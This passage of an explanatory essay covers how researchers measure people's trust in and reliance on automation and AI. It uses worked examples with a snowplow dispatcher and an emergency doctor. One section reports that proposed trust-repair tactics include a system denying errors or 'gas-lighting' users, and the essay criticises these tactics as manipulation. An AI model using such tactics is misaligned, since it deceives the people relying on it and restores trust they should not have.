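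Some engineers have a robot estimate its operator's trust largely from how often the operator interrupts it. This estimate can be badly wrong. Lewis and colleagues note that people rely too much on automation when their workload is high, so an operator may stop interrupting because she is busy. They also describe an experiment in which a robot led people to a room by a roundabout route before a simulated fire emergency. Even people who had rated the robot a poor guide then followed it during the emergency, and a log of their behavior would have shown only that they followed.

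Logs also don't record what happens away from the screen. Maria, the pharmacist, checked her system's verdicts in reference books and kept her list of results on paper. In the software's log, her most careful days might look like her most trusting ones. Employees who know their employer records every check may also start checking for show.

### Interviews about particular incidents

Interviewers can ask people why their trust changed. In the critical incident technique, which the psychologist John Flanagan described in 1954, they ask each person to recount a specific event in detail. Dorton and Harper (2022) used it in *A Naturalistic Investigation of Trust, AI, and Intelligence Work* to interview people who collect and analyze intelligence for the US government. Twenty-nine people described 30 incidents in which they had gained or lost trust in an AI system at work. The most common factors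 were the system's performance and whether people could understand its outputs, and most incidents involved at least two factors.

Dorton (2022), in *Supradyadic Trust in Artificial Intelligence*, reexamined the same incidents for the influence of other people. "Supradyadic" means beyond the pair of user and machine. He found 27 such influences, 17 of which occurred before the person had used the system. In ten of those 17, trust depended on whether users or other experts in the work had helped to develop the system. One participant complained that the developers "knew the math behind it" but could not translate it for users. In the other seven, trust depended on the people who had labeled or selected the system's data.

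Seven more influences arose during use. Some people gained trust when colleagues independently confirmed the AI's findings. Two lost trust because their coworkers had come to depend on the system and could no longer spot its errors. Another trusted it more because they could "yell across the hallway" and get it fixed. The last three arose after use, for example when colleagues passed on verifiably wrong outputs.

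Dorton writes the usual view of trust as a function of factors v₁ to vₘ, which concern the user and the machine in their surroundings. He then adds terms h₁ to hₙ for other people's dealings with the machine:

trust ~ f(v₁, …, vₘ, h₁, …, hₙ)

The formula doesn't specify how much each term matters, and Dorton calls it a "folk theory". He also doubts some of his own examples. An analyst who hears that careless people labeled the data may just be learning that the system performs badly, which is already one of the v's. Some of the incidents may be more about whether a system suits the work than whether people trust it.

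The interviews still turned up causes that the other methods would have missed. A rating would show that an analyst's trust had fallen, and a log would show that she had begun to check more, but neither would identify the people who labeled the data as a cause. However, people remember dramatic events better than gradual ones, and they may explain them in hindsight. Thirty incidents also can't show how common each cause is, because participants chose which incident to describe.

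### Following people for months or years

*How to Evaluate Trust in AI-Assisted Decision Making?* (Vereschak, Bailly and Caramiaux, 2021) surveys the methods of 83 papers and recommends that people interact with a system long enough to pass through several stages of trust. A single session may not be enough. Williams and colleagues suspect that some participants' trust responded differently in the second session than in the first, which took place only minutes earlier.

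In *AI, Metacognition, and the Verification Bottleneck*, Hümmer, Durner and colleagues (2026) surveyed students and staff at a German university campus three times over about six months. Each time, participants described their AI use and worked through four math problems, from a simple percentage to an optimization with several constraints. For each problem, they said whether they would consult ChatGPT. Those who used it also said whether they thought the solution was correct and whether they could prove it. The researchers then marked the answers. These are good questions for studying trust in a chatbot because they separate using it, believing it and being able to check it.

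The share of participants who used AI every day rose from 52.4 percent in the first survey to 95.7 percent in the third, but participants could not reliably tell when an answer to a hard problem was wrong. On the hardest problem, only 47.8 percent of answers were right, and participants' belief that their solutions were correct exceeded their accuracy by 34.6 percentage points. They were less confident that they could prove the solutions correct.

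The rise in daily use is less certain because the participants changed between surveys. Some dropped out and others joined, leaving 21 in the first survey, 36 in the second and 23 in the third. The percentages correspond to 11 daily users out of 21 in the first survey and 22 out of 23 in the third. These figures would be the same without anyone changing their habits if all ten people who did not use AI daily had left, and 11 people who did and one who did not had joined. That is an extreme case, and some people surely did start using AI more. But the researchers ran no statistical tests and had no comparison group, and they describe the results as exploratory.

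Losing participants is a particular problem for studies of trust, because people who distrust a system are the most likely to stop using it. The average trust of those who remain goes up even if nobody's trust has changed. Researchers can reduce the problem by comparing each person's answers only with that person's earlier answers, and by continuing to question people who have stopped using the system.

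Studies in aviation can last longer because pilots keep flying the same equipment. Wang and six co-authors (2025) reviewed more than 200 hours of test flights, made from 2021 to 2023, of an aircraft that can fly with or without a pilot. They used three existing models of trust, including Hoff and Bashir's three layers, to interpret how trust grew, held steady or declined. This shows that the models can describe past events, which is much easier than predicting future ones. The review also concentrated on normal operations, which would have included few serious failures to test anyone's trust.

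Trust in automation that rarely acts may need to be studied for years. Auto-GCAS, the automatic ground collision avoidance system on US fighter jets, takes control when a pilot is about to fly into the ground. Wright-Patterson Air Force Base's *AFOSR study evaluates trust in autonomous systems* describes a plan to follow operational pilots' trust in the system for four years, recording their experiences and concerns as they arose. Most pilots will probably never need the system to save them, so their trust has to come largely from training, other pilots' stories and any times it takes over when it shouldn't. Ratings collected after every flight would mostly cover flights on which the system did nothing.

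### Does asking change the answer?

Repeated questions may change the trust they are meant to measure. A person who knows another rating is coming may watch the machine more closely and notice errors she would otherwise have missed. The wording of a question can also draw attention to a possible weakness in the system. If a researcher had asked Nadia, the bookkeeper, in her first week how much she trusted the system with foreign invoices, Nadia might have started checking them three weeks earlier than she did.

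Thinking aloud could have a similar effect. Holliday and colleagues told participants to say why they thought AutoCoder behaved as it did. Those who saw no explanations had little information to base an answer on, and complained that they could not understand its decisions. They might have minded less if nobody had asked them to account for those decisions for an hour or more.

The picture experiment and the search for survivors can't show whether such effects are large, because everyone in them gave repeated ratings. To test this, researchers could randomly assign half the participants to rate their trust throughout and the other half to rate it only at the end, and log everyone's behavior. If the two groups' final ratings differ but their behavior doesn't, the repeated questions probably changed how people use the scale. If their behavior differs too, the questions changed how they work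 with the machine.

### Has trust risen, or become more selective?

A longer study could combine these methods to separate two changes that are easy to confuse. Suppose 160 bookkeepers start using AI systems that sort expenses, and researchers follow them for 12 weeks. Half of them, chosen at random, get a system that is right 98 percent of the time except on foreign invoices, where it is right 60 percent of the time. The other half get a system with the same accuracy rates, but its weak spot is travel claims. Each system's weak spot makes up 10 percent of the work. A senior accountant reviews the entries before the books close and sends back corrections, so the bookkeepers find out where their system was wrong.

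In weeks 1, 4, 8 and 12, half the people in each group rate the three statements of the short Jian scale separately for foreign invoices, travel claims and everything else. The other half give ratings only in week 12, to test whether answering the earlier surveys affects later ratings. The software logs which entries each person checks, by type. Researchers interview anyone who stops using the system, or whose rating changes by two points or more between surveys, to find out what happened. People who stop using the system stay in the study and keep answering the questions.

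The table shows two possible results for the group whose system is weak on foreign invoices. The overall figures weight each kind of work by its volume.

| | Trust in invoices | Trust in other work | Overall trust | Invoices checked | Other work checked | All entries checked |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Week 1 | 4 | 4 | 4.0 | 80% | 80% | 80% |
| Week 12, if trust rose | 6 | 6 | 6.0 | 20% | 20% | 20% |
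| Week 12, if trust became more selective | 2 | 6 | 5.6 | 80% | 20% | 26% |

The overall figures alone would show a rise in trust in both cases. The cases differ in the gap between ratings for the two kinds of work, which stays at zero in the first and grows to 4 points in the second. If the ratings diverge but people check invoices no more often than anything else, the interviews may show why. For example, people may have been short of time.

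The second group lets researchers test whether people learned this selectivity from the system. If bookkeepers distrust any software with foreign invoices, whatever its record, both groups will end up trusting their systems less with those invoices. If they are learning from experience, the second group will come to distrust its system with travel claims instead.

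## Is calibrated trust the right goal for designers?

A designer could measure someone's trust in a machine perfectly and still not know how much that person should trust it. Lee and See say that trust should be calibrated, meaning that it should match what the machine can do. In *Measures for explainable AI*, Hoffman and colleagues call calibration a metaphor and object that it treats trust as one state moving toward "some single stable and ideal value". They think this is wrong because people trust and mistrust the same machine in several ways at once.

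The calibration metaphor comes from measuring instruments. A technician calibrates a kitchen scale by putting a one-pound weight on it and adjusting the scale until it shows one pound. In Lee and See's version, the machine's capability is the weight and the person's trust is the reading. A calibrated instrument's reading can change, as when a thermometer correctly shows 40 degrees at dawn and 65 at noon. The metaphor alone therefore doesn't imply that there is one ideal level of trust.

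### Lee and See's feedback loop

The rest of Lee and See's account doesn't commit them to one level of trust either. They describe trust, reliance and experience as a closed loop, in which each affects the next. This loop trapped the operator who had switched off her controller.

Lee and See also warn that trust can follow changes in capability too slowly, which makes reliance unstable. If a machine alternates between good and poor weeks, a user whose trust lags by a week will rely on it in the poor ones. Lee and See criticize theories of decision making that ignore time, and write that appropriate reliance requires "continuous recalibration". Their model includes exploratory behavior, in which people knowingly accept worse performance for a while to learn how a machine behaves.

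Lee and See's account also allows for different levels of trust in different functions. In the pasteurization experiments, a fault in one automatic controller did not lower people's trust in similar controllers that worked independently. Lee and See want a person's trust, T(k, t), to match the machine's capability, C(k, t), for every task k and at every time t, so the ideal level of trust can differ between tasks and change over time.

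So the charge is unfair to Lee and See, though fairer to the many researchers who use their terms but give a trust scale only once and compare average scores.

Hoffman is not consistent about calibration either. He treats calibrated trust as a goal in his 2009 essay and also writes of calibration in his 2013 essay. *Measures for explainable AI* criticizes the standard but keeps much of it. It holds that users should know "whether, when, and why to trust" a system, and that mistrust is as appropriate as trust when the user has good grounds for it. This still requires calibration, because users can know when to trust a machine only if their trust matches what it can do on each task.

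### Capability depends on the user

Lee and See provide some of the evidence for a better objection to calibration. They report that a small fault with unpredictable results lowered people's trust more than a large constant error did. People could also come to trust a machine with a systematic fault once they knew how to deal with it.

Suppose a cook has an oven thermometer that always reads 25 degrees too high. It is useless to her until she finds this out. Then she can subtract 25, and it is as good as a perfect one. Another thermometer is wrong by at most 10 degrees, but she can't correct its errors because they could be in either direction. The first thermometer's capability, and so how much she should trust it, depends on what she knows about it.

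Lee and See partly allow for this. They say trust can rest on three kinds of information: what a machine does (performance), how it works (process) and why its designers made it (purpose). They advise designers to show how past performance varied with the situation, reveal intermediate results and simplify the machine's algorithms. They suggest that a simpler, less capable machine may sometimes be better if people can understand it well enough to use it properly.

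Designers who follow that advice can change the machine as well as the user's understanding of it. But most of the advice is about what the machine should show the user, and much less is about what the user could tell the machine.

### Automation that responds to people

Some researchers want designers to pay more attention to that second direction. In *Meaningful Control in Human-AI Systems*, Chiou and Lee argue that better information about an AI system will not be enough for people to work well with it in the long run. (This is Jessica Lee, not the John Lee of Lee and See, though he also helped develop this view.) They call their approach relational because its smallest unit of study is a pair, such as one person and one machine. On this view, designers should support an ongoing process of trusting by building automation that responds to people, instead of treating more trust, or even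 accurate trust, as the goal.

Chiou and Lee call this quality responsivity, the ability to anticipate what would be useful and provide it in varied situations. The relational view uses four concepts to analyze how responsivity works: situation, semiotics, sequence and strategy.

Ruth dispatches eight snowplows for a small city, and an AI system recommends where each driver should go next. On the first night of a storm she overrides 10 of its 40 recommendations. Twice the system was wrong about the state of a road. The other eight times it picked a driver who was close to the legal limit on working hours, which it had no data on.

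The situation is what each side is trying to achieve and what it needs from the other. The city wants its main roads open, and its engineers designed the system for that. Ruth wants the same, but she must also keep exhausted drivers off the road. She can't watch every street, and the system has no data on who is tired.

Semiotics is the study of signs and how people interpret them. When Ruth overrides a recommendation, the log records only that she rejected it. An engineer reading the log might conclude that she distrusts the system's knowledge of the roads. When Ruth sees the same tired driver recommended again, she might conclude that the whole system is careless.

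The sequence is the order in which things happen. If the system prompts Ruth for a reason after her first override, she has to explain only once. If it never does, she will have to override it eight times, and by the eighth she may have stopped reading its recommendations.

A strategy is a pattern of behavior across many such exchanges. The engineers could make the system accept overrides on drivers' hours but display an objection if an override would leave the road to the hospital closed. Ruth could accept recommendations for quiet streets and save her attention for the rest.

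A designer who aimed only at calibrated trust might show Ruth that 30 of the 40 recommendations (75 percent) were acceptable and that most of the errors involved drivers' hours. She would know when to be careful the next night, but she would still have to make the same corrections. A responsive system would account for drivers' hours after her explanation. If it made only the two road errors the next night, 95 percent of its recommendations would be acceptable.

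Ruth would then need to trust the system more, or she would waste time checking it. Responsive automation therefore still requires calibration, and may even make it harder, because the machine's capability changes whenever someone corrects it.

Chiou and Lee acknowledge that the relational view is abstract and that a useful concept has to be testable. To make it testable, they and their colleagues listed 15 problems that arise when people work with machines, and grouped them into five criteria for a responsive machine:

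- **Ability:** it has the information, time and equipment for the task, and lets people know promptly when it does not.
- **Human-centeredness:** it anticipates a person's needs and notices when they have missed something important.
- **Collaboration:** it is clear who is doing what, and the machine takes the initiative when that is appropriate.
- **Contextualization:** it keeps track of its surroundings, including changes in its own capabilities.
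- **Prioritization:** it puts shared goals ahead of one person's conflicting goals.

Under the last criterion, a responsive machine will not always do what its user wants. If Ruth tried to send every plow to her own neighborhood, the system should put the city's interests ahead of hers.

The team then searched the research literature, found 2,981 titles and judged 315 of them highly relevant. Chiou and Lee report substantial support for each criterion and no sign of a missing one. But the team used search terms such as "adaptability" and "trust", which are more likely to find support for the listed criteria than to find criteria the list left out. The team had not yet turned the list into a finished instrument or tested it with users.

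### Who depends on whom

Matthew Johnson and Jeffrey Bradshaw, two of Hoffman's co-authors, start from interdependence, the ways people and machines rely on each other to do a job. Some interdependence is required, as when Ruth cannot know the temperature of a bridge across town without a sensor or a driver. Some is optional, as when the system suggests a route she could have planned herself. Johnson and Bradshaw want designers to go through a job task by task, asking who can do each part, who could help, and what they would need from each other.

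They also ask for three properties in any machine that people work with closely. People should be able to see what it is doing (observability), anticipate what it will do next (predictability) and change its course (directability).

These properties affect how much a person can sensibly hand over, even when they don't change the machine's accuracy. Suppose two dispatch systems are each right 95 percent of the time. With the first, Ruth sees every route before the plow leaves and can change it in seconds. With the second, she learns of a mistake when a stuck driver calls. Expecting 95 percent success is well calibrated in both cases, but she has good reason to leave much more to the first system.

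Lee and See could accept this, since perceived risk also influences reliance in their model. But Johnson and Bradshaw's advice would lead a designer to spend more effort on making mistakes visible and easy to reverse, which may help Ruth more than making her expectations a few points more accurate.

### Repairing and dampening trust

De Visser, Peeters and colleagues (2020) keep the word calibration in *Towards a Theory of Longitudinal Trust Calibration in Human–Robot Teams*, and define it as a process over time in which teammates continually update their trust to reduce the errors in what they expect of each other. Their theory covers software agents as well as robots.

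De Visser and colleagues' central idea is relationship equity, a running balance of the good and bad things that two teammates have done to each other. They were inspired by psychologist John Gottman's research on couples, which followed trust from moment to moment. They expect teammates with a high balance to work together informally, and teammates with a low balance to want explicit rules about who does what and who checks the work.

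Calibration can be passive or active. In passive calibration, people watch how a teammate performs. In active calibration, a robot estimates what its human partner expects and intervenes if that expectation seems wrong. For example, it can dampen trust that is too high by warning that it may perform badly in the current conditions, or repair trust that is too low by apologizing or explaining an error.

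De Visser and colleagues distinguish four outcomes, which the snowplow system can illustrate.

| | The system then lets Ruth down | The system performs as she expects |
|---|---|---|
| **It warned her** | Hit: she was prepared | False alarm: she may come to trust it too little |
| **It did not warn her** | Miss: it now has to repair her trust | Correct rejection: nothing needs to be done |

One weakness of the theory is that a high balance can protect trust that ought to fall. De Visser and colleagues suggest that a relationship with plenty of equity can absorb a violation of trust without much damage. That is good in a friendship, but the officers of the *Royal Majesty* needed their trust in the GPS receiver to drop quickly despite its good record. A machine that does 100 things right and then fails three times in a row still has a balance of 97.

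The other weakness is that the list of repair methods includes not only apologies and explanations but also denying responsibility, blaming someone else, playing down the error and "gas-lighting" (stating that no error occurred). Any of these might raise trust, but not all of them would make it more accurate. If the system left a road unplowed because a sensor had died, telling Ruth about the sensor would help her decide when to rely on the system, while telling her that nothing had gone wrong would restore trust she should not have. Designers need a standard for separating honest repair from manipulation, and the match between trust and capability provides one, which is a good reason not to give up calibration altogether.

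De Visser and colleagues offer their theory as a set of propositions for others to test. They say it is not ready to run on a computer, and they deliberately leave open how to measure trust. In a later workshop paper, de Visser, Momen and colleagues (2023) still aim for calibration, but they want it to happen in real time and in both directions between people and machines.

### Active exploration for trusting

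Hoffman's own proposal gives more of the work to the user. In the 2013 essay, he and his co-authors call for "active exploration for trusting", in which people investigate a machine while they work with it. Users need to notice signs that their trust is misplaced, probe the machine to try to disprove their beliefs about it, trace a bad result to its source, and recover from it. Ruth's system could support all four activities.

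At 3 a.m. the system ranks a river bridge 31st out of 40 places to salt because a sensor reads the surface temperature as 36°F. A mark beside the ranking shows Ruth that this reading has not changed for six hours, although every nearby sensor now reads below freezing. The mark signals that she should not take the ranking on trust.

Ruth believes that the system ranks bridges sensibly. She tries to prove herself wrong, because looking for more rankings that seem right would only make her surer. She enters an imaginary temperature of 28°F and the bridge jumps to second place, so her belief survives the test. Then she asks a passing driver to measure the surface temperature, to test her belief that the sensor is working. He gets 27°F, so that belief was false.

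Next, she traces the error. The system lists the data behind each ranking, and the list shows that it used the same sensor for two ramps near the bridge. To recover, she sends trucks to all three places and tells the system to ignore the sensor. The system recalculates the rankings and lists every earlier decision that depended on the bad readings. Ruth goes on trusting it with the other 37 places.

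A system like this would need to check its inputs against one another, run imaginary cases without sending out real plows, and record the data behind each recommendation. An ordinary decision aid might lack these features. The imaginary cases have an advantage over the exploratory behavior that Lee and See describe, because Ruth can learn how the system behaves without making the roads worse.

But exploration takes time, and a dispatcher in a blizzard has little to spare. It also requires an independent way to check, in this case a driver with a thermometer. And people have to notice the signs, which the officers of the *Royal Majesty* failed to do.

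### What have researchers tested?

No published study seems to have tested a system that supports all four activities. The 2013 essay is a proposal, and the evidence for it comes from experiments on separate parts of the idea or on related methods.

The evidence on probing comes from studies described in *Measures for explainable AI*. Participants watched replays of a strategy game between two software agents. The researchers paused the replay every few decisions and asked participants to predict an agent's next action. After it resumed, participants described what the agent did and explained its choice. Hoffman and colleagues conclude that such reflection improves people's understanding. The task resembles Ruth's attempts to disprove her beliefs, because a prediction can turn out wrong. However, understanding an agent in a game differs from relying on automation at the right times in one's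 own work.

Lee and See report three encouraging results on helping people judge when to trust automation. In one experiment, a display used brightness to show how reliable each source of information was, and people gave more weight to the reliable ones. In another, training helped air traffic controllers match their trust in decision aids to the situations in which the aids worked well. In the third, an automated system monitored the engines in a flight simulator. After people took over the monitoring for just 10 minutes, they became much better at detecting the automation's failures.

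Researchers have also tested warnings that prompt people to reconsider their trust. In 2020 Kazuo Okamura and Seiji Yamada had 116 people inspect roads for potholes with a simulated drone. For each inspection, participants could use the drone's automatic detector, which became less reliable in some weather, or look for potholes themselves. When someone's choices suggested that they were trusting the detector too much, the system gave them a simple cue. The cues led overtrusting participants to adjust their reliance on the detector.

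This supports active calibration, but the system had an advantage in the experiment because its designers knew how the weather affected the detector. The system could therefore detect when people were relying on it too much. A real system often fails for reasons its designers did not foresee, and then it has no basis for a warning. Ruth needed a way to investigate, because a warning that appeared only in heavy snow would not have helped with a sensor that had stopped working.

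Trust repair has some experimental support too, and its timing seems to matter. Paul Robinette, Ayanna Howard and Alan Wagner (2015) put 319 people through a simulated office evacuation with a robot guide that had already made a mistake. An apology, a promise to do better or an extra reason to trust the robot could restore people's trust if it came when the robot next asked them to follow it, but not if it came immediately after the mistake. Restoring trust with a few words is useful when the robot deserves it but dangerous otherwise.

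### What do the two sides disagree about?

Part of the dispute is over the meaning of "calibration". Hoffman and colleagues use it for movement toward one fixed level, while Lee and See, like de Visser and colleagues, use it for continual adjustment. After Ruth finds the dead sensor, her trust is lower for three places and unchanged for 37. Hoffman would call this active exploration, and Lee and See could call it recalibration with high functional specificity. Both descriptions are correct. Chiou (2024), in *Failing to Grasp our Failure to Grasp Automation Failure*, sees benefits in letting several definitions of such terms coexist, which is reasonable as long as researchers explain which one they are using.

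Designers who aim for calibration mostly try to make users' expectations more accurate. Chiou and Johnson would put more effort into changing the machine and how the work is organized, so that people can correct the machine and recover from its errors. They would also judge success differently. A perfectly calibrated dispatcher can spend all night overriding a bad system and still have roads full of snow, so the results that the person and machine achieve together are the better final test. Calibration is still needed along the way, because a night without accidents may only mean that a user who trusted the system too much was lucky.

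The remaining disagreement is about whether designers can tell people where a machine works or whether people have to find out for themselves. An experiment could help settle this by having two groups of dispatchers use the same system. One group would see up-to-date accuracy figures for each kind of road. The other would see no figures but could enter imaginary cases and trace the data behind each recommendation. Both groups would practice until their trust matched the system's accuracy equally well. Then the researchers would make a sensor stick, a kind of failure neither group had seen before.

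If both groups caught the problem equally quickly, accuracy figures would be enough, and exploration would be a slower way to reach the same result. If the second group caught it sooner, people with equally well-calibrated trust would differ in how well they handle a new failure, and designers would need to aim for more than calibration.

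## How can we tell whether people rely on an AI when they should?

Appropriate reliance means relying on a machine only where doing so gives the better result. Questionnaires measure this poorly. In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), people's ratings of how much they relied on an AI accounted for only 18 percent of the variation in how often they followed its advice. Researchers therefore study the decisions people make.

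### Why agreement is a poor measure

The simplest measure is the agreement rate, the share of a person's final answers that match the AI's. In 2019 Vivian Lai and Chenhao Tan asked people to judge whether hotel reviews were genuine, and measured "trust" as the percentage of cases in which participants followed the AI. Scharowski, Perrig and colleagues object in *Trust and Reliance in XAI* (2022) that following advice is reliance, not trust. A high agreement rate also doesn't show that the reliance was appropriate.

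Suppose Hana, an emergency doctor, looks at 100 X-rays and decides whether each one shows a broken bone. An AI also gives an answer for each one, and a specialist later determines the correct answer.

| | AI right | AI wrong |
|---|---|---|
| **Hana right at first** | 56 | 14 |
| **Hana wrong at first** | 24 | 6 |

Hana gets 70 cases right on her own, and the AI gets 80 right. They give the same answer in 62 cases (the 56 where both are right and the 6 where both are wrong), so her agreement rate would be 62 percent even if she never looked at the AI's answers.

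Now suppose she looks, and changes 25 of her answers to match. Her agreement rate is then 87 percent, whether or not the changes helped her. If 24 of the changes corrected her mistakes, she would finish with 93 right answers. If 14 replaced right answers with wrong ones, she would finish with 67, fewer than she got working alone.

*Knowing About Knowing* (2023) also uses the switch fraction, which counts only the cases where the person and the AI disagreed at first. Hana's is 25 out of 38, or 66 percent. This measure leaves out the 62 cases where she and the AI agreed at first, but it still doesn't distinguish good changes from bad ones. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, which reviews 22 studies, found each of these two measures in eight of them.

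### Answer, advice, answer again

To tell whether the AI helped or misled Hana, researchers need to know what she would have answered without it. Most use a design from research on human advice, in which the person answers, sees the advice, and then answers again, as participants did in the chatbot experiments. Twenty of the 22 studies in the review used some version of this design.

Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues (2023), in *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice*, use the first answers to define two scores, each between 0 and 1:

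relative AI reliance = cases where the person adopts correct advice after a wrong first answer / all cases where the first answer was wrong and the advice was right

relative self-reliance = cases where the person keeps a correct first answer against wrong advice / all cases where the first answer was right and the advice was wrong

Both scores leave out cases where the person's first answer matches the advice. If Hana and the AI both see a break and she keeps her answer, nobody can tell whether she relied on the AI or on herself. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) excludes these cases for the same reason.

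Suppose Hana switches to the AI's answer in 18 of the 24 cases where only the AI is right, and keeps her own answer in 7 of the 14 where only she is right. Her relative AI reliance is 18/24, or 0.75, and her relative self-reliance is 7/14, or 0.50. She gets 56 + 18 + 7 = 81 answers right, one more than the AI alone.

An older but still common method counts every wrong final answer that follows wrong advice as overreliance. By this method, Hana overrelied in 13 of the 20 cases where the AI was wrong, or 65 percent. But in six of those 13 cases, she had made the same mistake before she saw the advice. Excluding those six leaves 7 out of 14, or 50 percent.

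Schemmer and colleagues also give a condition for doing better than the AI alone:

relative self-reliance × cases where only the person was right > (1 − relative AI reliance) × cases where only the AI was right

For Hana this is 0.50 × 14 > 0.25 × 24, or 7 > 6. Compared with following the AI every time, she gained seven right answers by resisting bad advice and lost six by refusing good advice. Schemmer and colleagues call reliance appropriate, in terms of performance, if the person with advice does better than both the person alone and the AI alone. Hana passes by a single X-ray, but the two scores are more informative than the pass because they show that she gave up half of the right answers that the AI challenged.

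The two measures have to be read together, though. Schemmer and colleagues used them in a study where people tried to spot fake hotel reviews. Among the 100 people who saw the AI's advice without an explanation, relative AI reliance was 29.6 percent and relative self-reliance was 71.9 percent. The researchers took the second figure as a sign that people could recognize wrong advice. But people still gave up 28.1 percent of their right answers when the advice was wrong, and they switched only slightly more often (29.6 percent) when they were wrong and the advice was right. They seem to have mostly kept their own answers whether or not the advice was good. Someone who switched at random would have scores that add up to about 1, and theirs add up to 1.015. Hana's add up to 1.25, so she has some ability to tell good advice from bad.

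A single combined score can hide differences between how well people use good advice and how well they resist bad advice. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), explanations raised an overall measure of appropriate reliance by 2.1 and 3.8 percentage points in two comparisons, but people were no better at overriding wrong advice. In Schemmer and colleagues' experiment, people who trusted the AI more were slightly better at using good advice (relative AI reliance) and slightly worse at resisting bad advice (relative self-reliance).

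Another difficulty is that good AI systems make few mistakes. Only 14 of Hana's 100 X-rays count toward her relative self-reliance, so one different decision would change it by 7 points. Schemmer and colleagues' AI was 86 percent accurate, but they chose reviews so that it was wrong on half of them. This gave them more errors to study, but it also made the AI's advice much less accurate than it would normally have been.

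### Following reliance over time

Hana's scores also don't show whether her reliance on the AI changed as she worked. Suppose the 100 X-rays came in two batches of 50, each with the same mix of cases.

| | First 50 | Second 50 |
|---|---|---|
| Adopted correct advice after a wrong first answer | 6 of 12 | 12 of 12 |
| Kept a correct first answer against wrong advice | 6 of 7 | 1 of 7 |
| Final answers that match the AI's | 38 (76%) | 49 (98%) |
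| Right final answers | 40 | 41 |

Hana has almost stopped using her own judgment. In the second batch she overruled the AI only once. A supervisor who checked only results would be satisfied, because her accuracy went up slightly. Her scores for the whole period, 0.75 and 0.50, don't reflect how she worked in either batch.

The change does little harm as long as the AI stays as good as it was. Suppose a software update then makes the AI worse, so that in the next 50 cases both are right in 21, only the AI in 10, only Hana in 14 and neither in 5. On her own, she would still get 35 right. With her habits from the first batch, she would get 21 + 5 + 12 = 38. With her habits from the second, she would get 21 + 10 + 2 = 33, which is fewer than she would get without the AI.

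A researcher would have to calculate both scores for each period to detect this early, and few do. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* notes that most studies measure reliance in one-off interactions, and that few look at how reliance changes along with a system's performance. The small numbers also make a gradual slide hard to detect. A drop from 6 of 7 to 1 of 7 is unlikely to be luck, but a drop from 6 to 4 easily could be, so a researcher would need far more cases or doctors.

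### Too much reliance, or reliance in the wrong cases?

Hana can follow the AI too often, too rarely, or in the wrong cases. *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (Guo, Wu and colleagues, 2024) separates these mistakes. (This is Ziyang Guo, not the Guo who helped develop the Beta model.) The paper defines a person's reliance level as the share of disagreements in which the person goes with the AI, so Hana's is 25 out of 38.

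They compare the person with an imaginary rational decision-maker who sees the same case and both answers, knows how likely each answer is to be right in cases of that kind, and chooses the more likely one. Suppose 24 of the 38 disagreements are about adults, and the AI is right in 20 of them. The other 14 are about children, and the AI is right in only 4. The rational decision-maker would follow the AI on adults and Hana on children, and get 56 + 20 + 10 = 86 right. Always following the AI would get 80 right, so good judgment could add six right answers, compared with the one that Hana's judgment added.

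To find out where the other five went, Guo and colleagues ask how well the rational decision-maker would do at Hana's reliance level. Hana followed the AI 25 times, and the ideal number is 24. The rational decision-maker would have to follow it on one child's X-ray as well, where the AI is right 4 times in 14 and Hana 10 times in 14. That costs 6/14 of a right answer on average, which leaves 85.57. The framework then gives two losses, each as a share of the six answers that judgment could have added:

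reliance loss = (86 − 85.57) / 6 = 0.07

discrimination loss = (85.57 − 81) / 6 = 0.76

Hana followed the AI about as often as she should have, but in the wrong cases. It might help to tell her that the AI is bad at cases involving children's bones, but general advice to trust it a little less would hardly help.

Even this analysis can mislead if it covers the whole period at once. Hana followed the AI in 7 of 19 disagreements in the first batch and 18 of 19 in the second. If both batches had the same mix of adults and children, she should have followed it 12 times in each, so she relied on it too little in the first and too much in the second. Her total of 25 was still close to the ideal total of 24.

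Guo and colleagues applied the framework to data from three earlier experiments. In one, Gagan Bansal and colleagues gave people an AI's help with law-school admission questions and suspected that explanations made them rely on it too much. Guo and colleagues found that people did follow the AI more often than was ideal, but that this lowered their performance only slightly. Most of their loss in performance came from following it on the wrong questions. In Lai and Tan's experiment, the AI was so much better than the participants that even a rational decision-maker would have gained almost nothing from their answers, so the experiment was unlikely to show people improving on the AI.

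In the third experiment, by Riccardo Fogliato and colleagues, participants predicted whether defendants would be rearrested. Only some answered before seeing the AI's prediction. Those who did came closer to the ideal reliance level but were slightly worse at choosing when to follow the AI. Asking for a first answer therefore changes the behavior that researchers want to measure. Schemmer and colleagues acknowledge this and suggest that people may cling to an answer they have already given. They regard their scores as an approximation of how people behave when they see the advice from the start.

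The framework's weak point is its rational decision-maker. Researchers have to estimate what such a person could have known, which is hard because every X-ray is different. If they assume a rational person could have foreseen the outcome of each case, the best possible result rises from 86 to 94, which no real doctor could reach. Guo and colleagues used this generous estimate for their main results, then grouped similar cases to get a more cautious one, and their conclusions held.

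### Stakes and the cost of checking

Counting right answers treats all mistakes as equally bad. Guo and colleagues count payoffs instead, which can change which answer Hana should choose. Suppose she sees a break and the AI does not, and the AI is right in 80 percent of such disagreements. Missing a break does 10 units of harm, and an unnecessary splint does 1. If she follows the AI, the expected harm is 0.2 × 10 = 2. If she keeps her own answer, it is 0.8 × 1 = 0.8, so she should keep it even though it is probably wrong. Relative AI reliance would score her choice as a mistake in eight out of ten such cases.

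But when the two answers are equally good bets, it makes no difference how often she follows the AI, so there is no point in saying she relies on it too much or too little.

Hana can often also check the AI's answer before she decides, for example by asking a colleague. Suppose a check takes 2 minutes and catches every mistake, and a mistake wastes an hour of the hospital's time. If the AI is wrong 5 percent of the time, a check saves 3 minutes on average and is worth making. If the AI is wrong 1 percent of the time, a check saves 36 seconds on average, which is less than the 2 minutes it takes. Hana would then be right not to check, even though she would accept a wrong answer about once in a hundred cases. People seem to make rough calculations like this. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* describes evidence that people rely on an AI less readily for an email to their boss than for judging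 the mood of a tweet.

Checking an AI's work may be useful even when the check finds no mistake. *Verification Learning Theory* (2026) predicts that people who believe an assistant sometimes makes mistakes will check it more, and will judge better without it months later, even if it never made a mistake. The theory still needs testing. If it is correct, a two-minute check that finds nothing today helps Hana keep the skill she needs to notice when the AI gets worse.

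### Can it be right to follow wrong advice?

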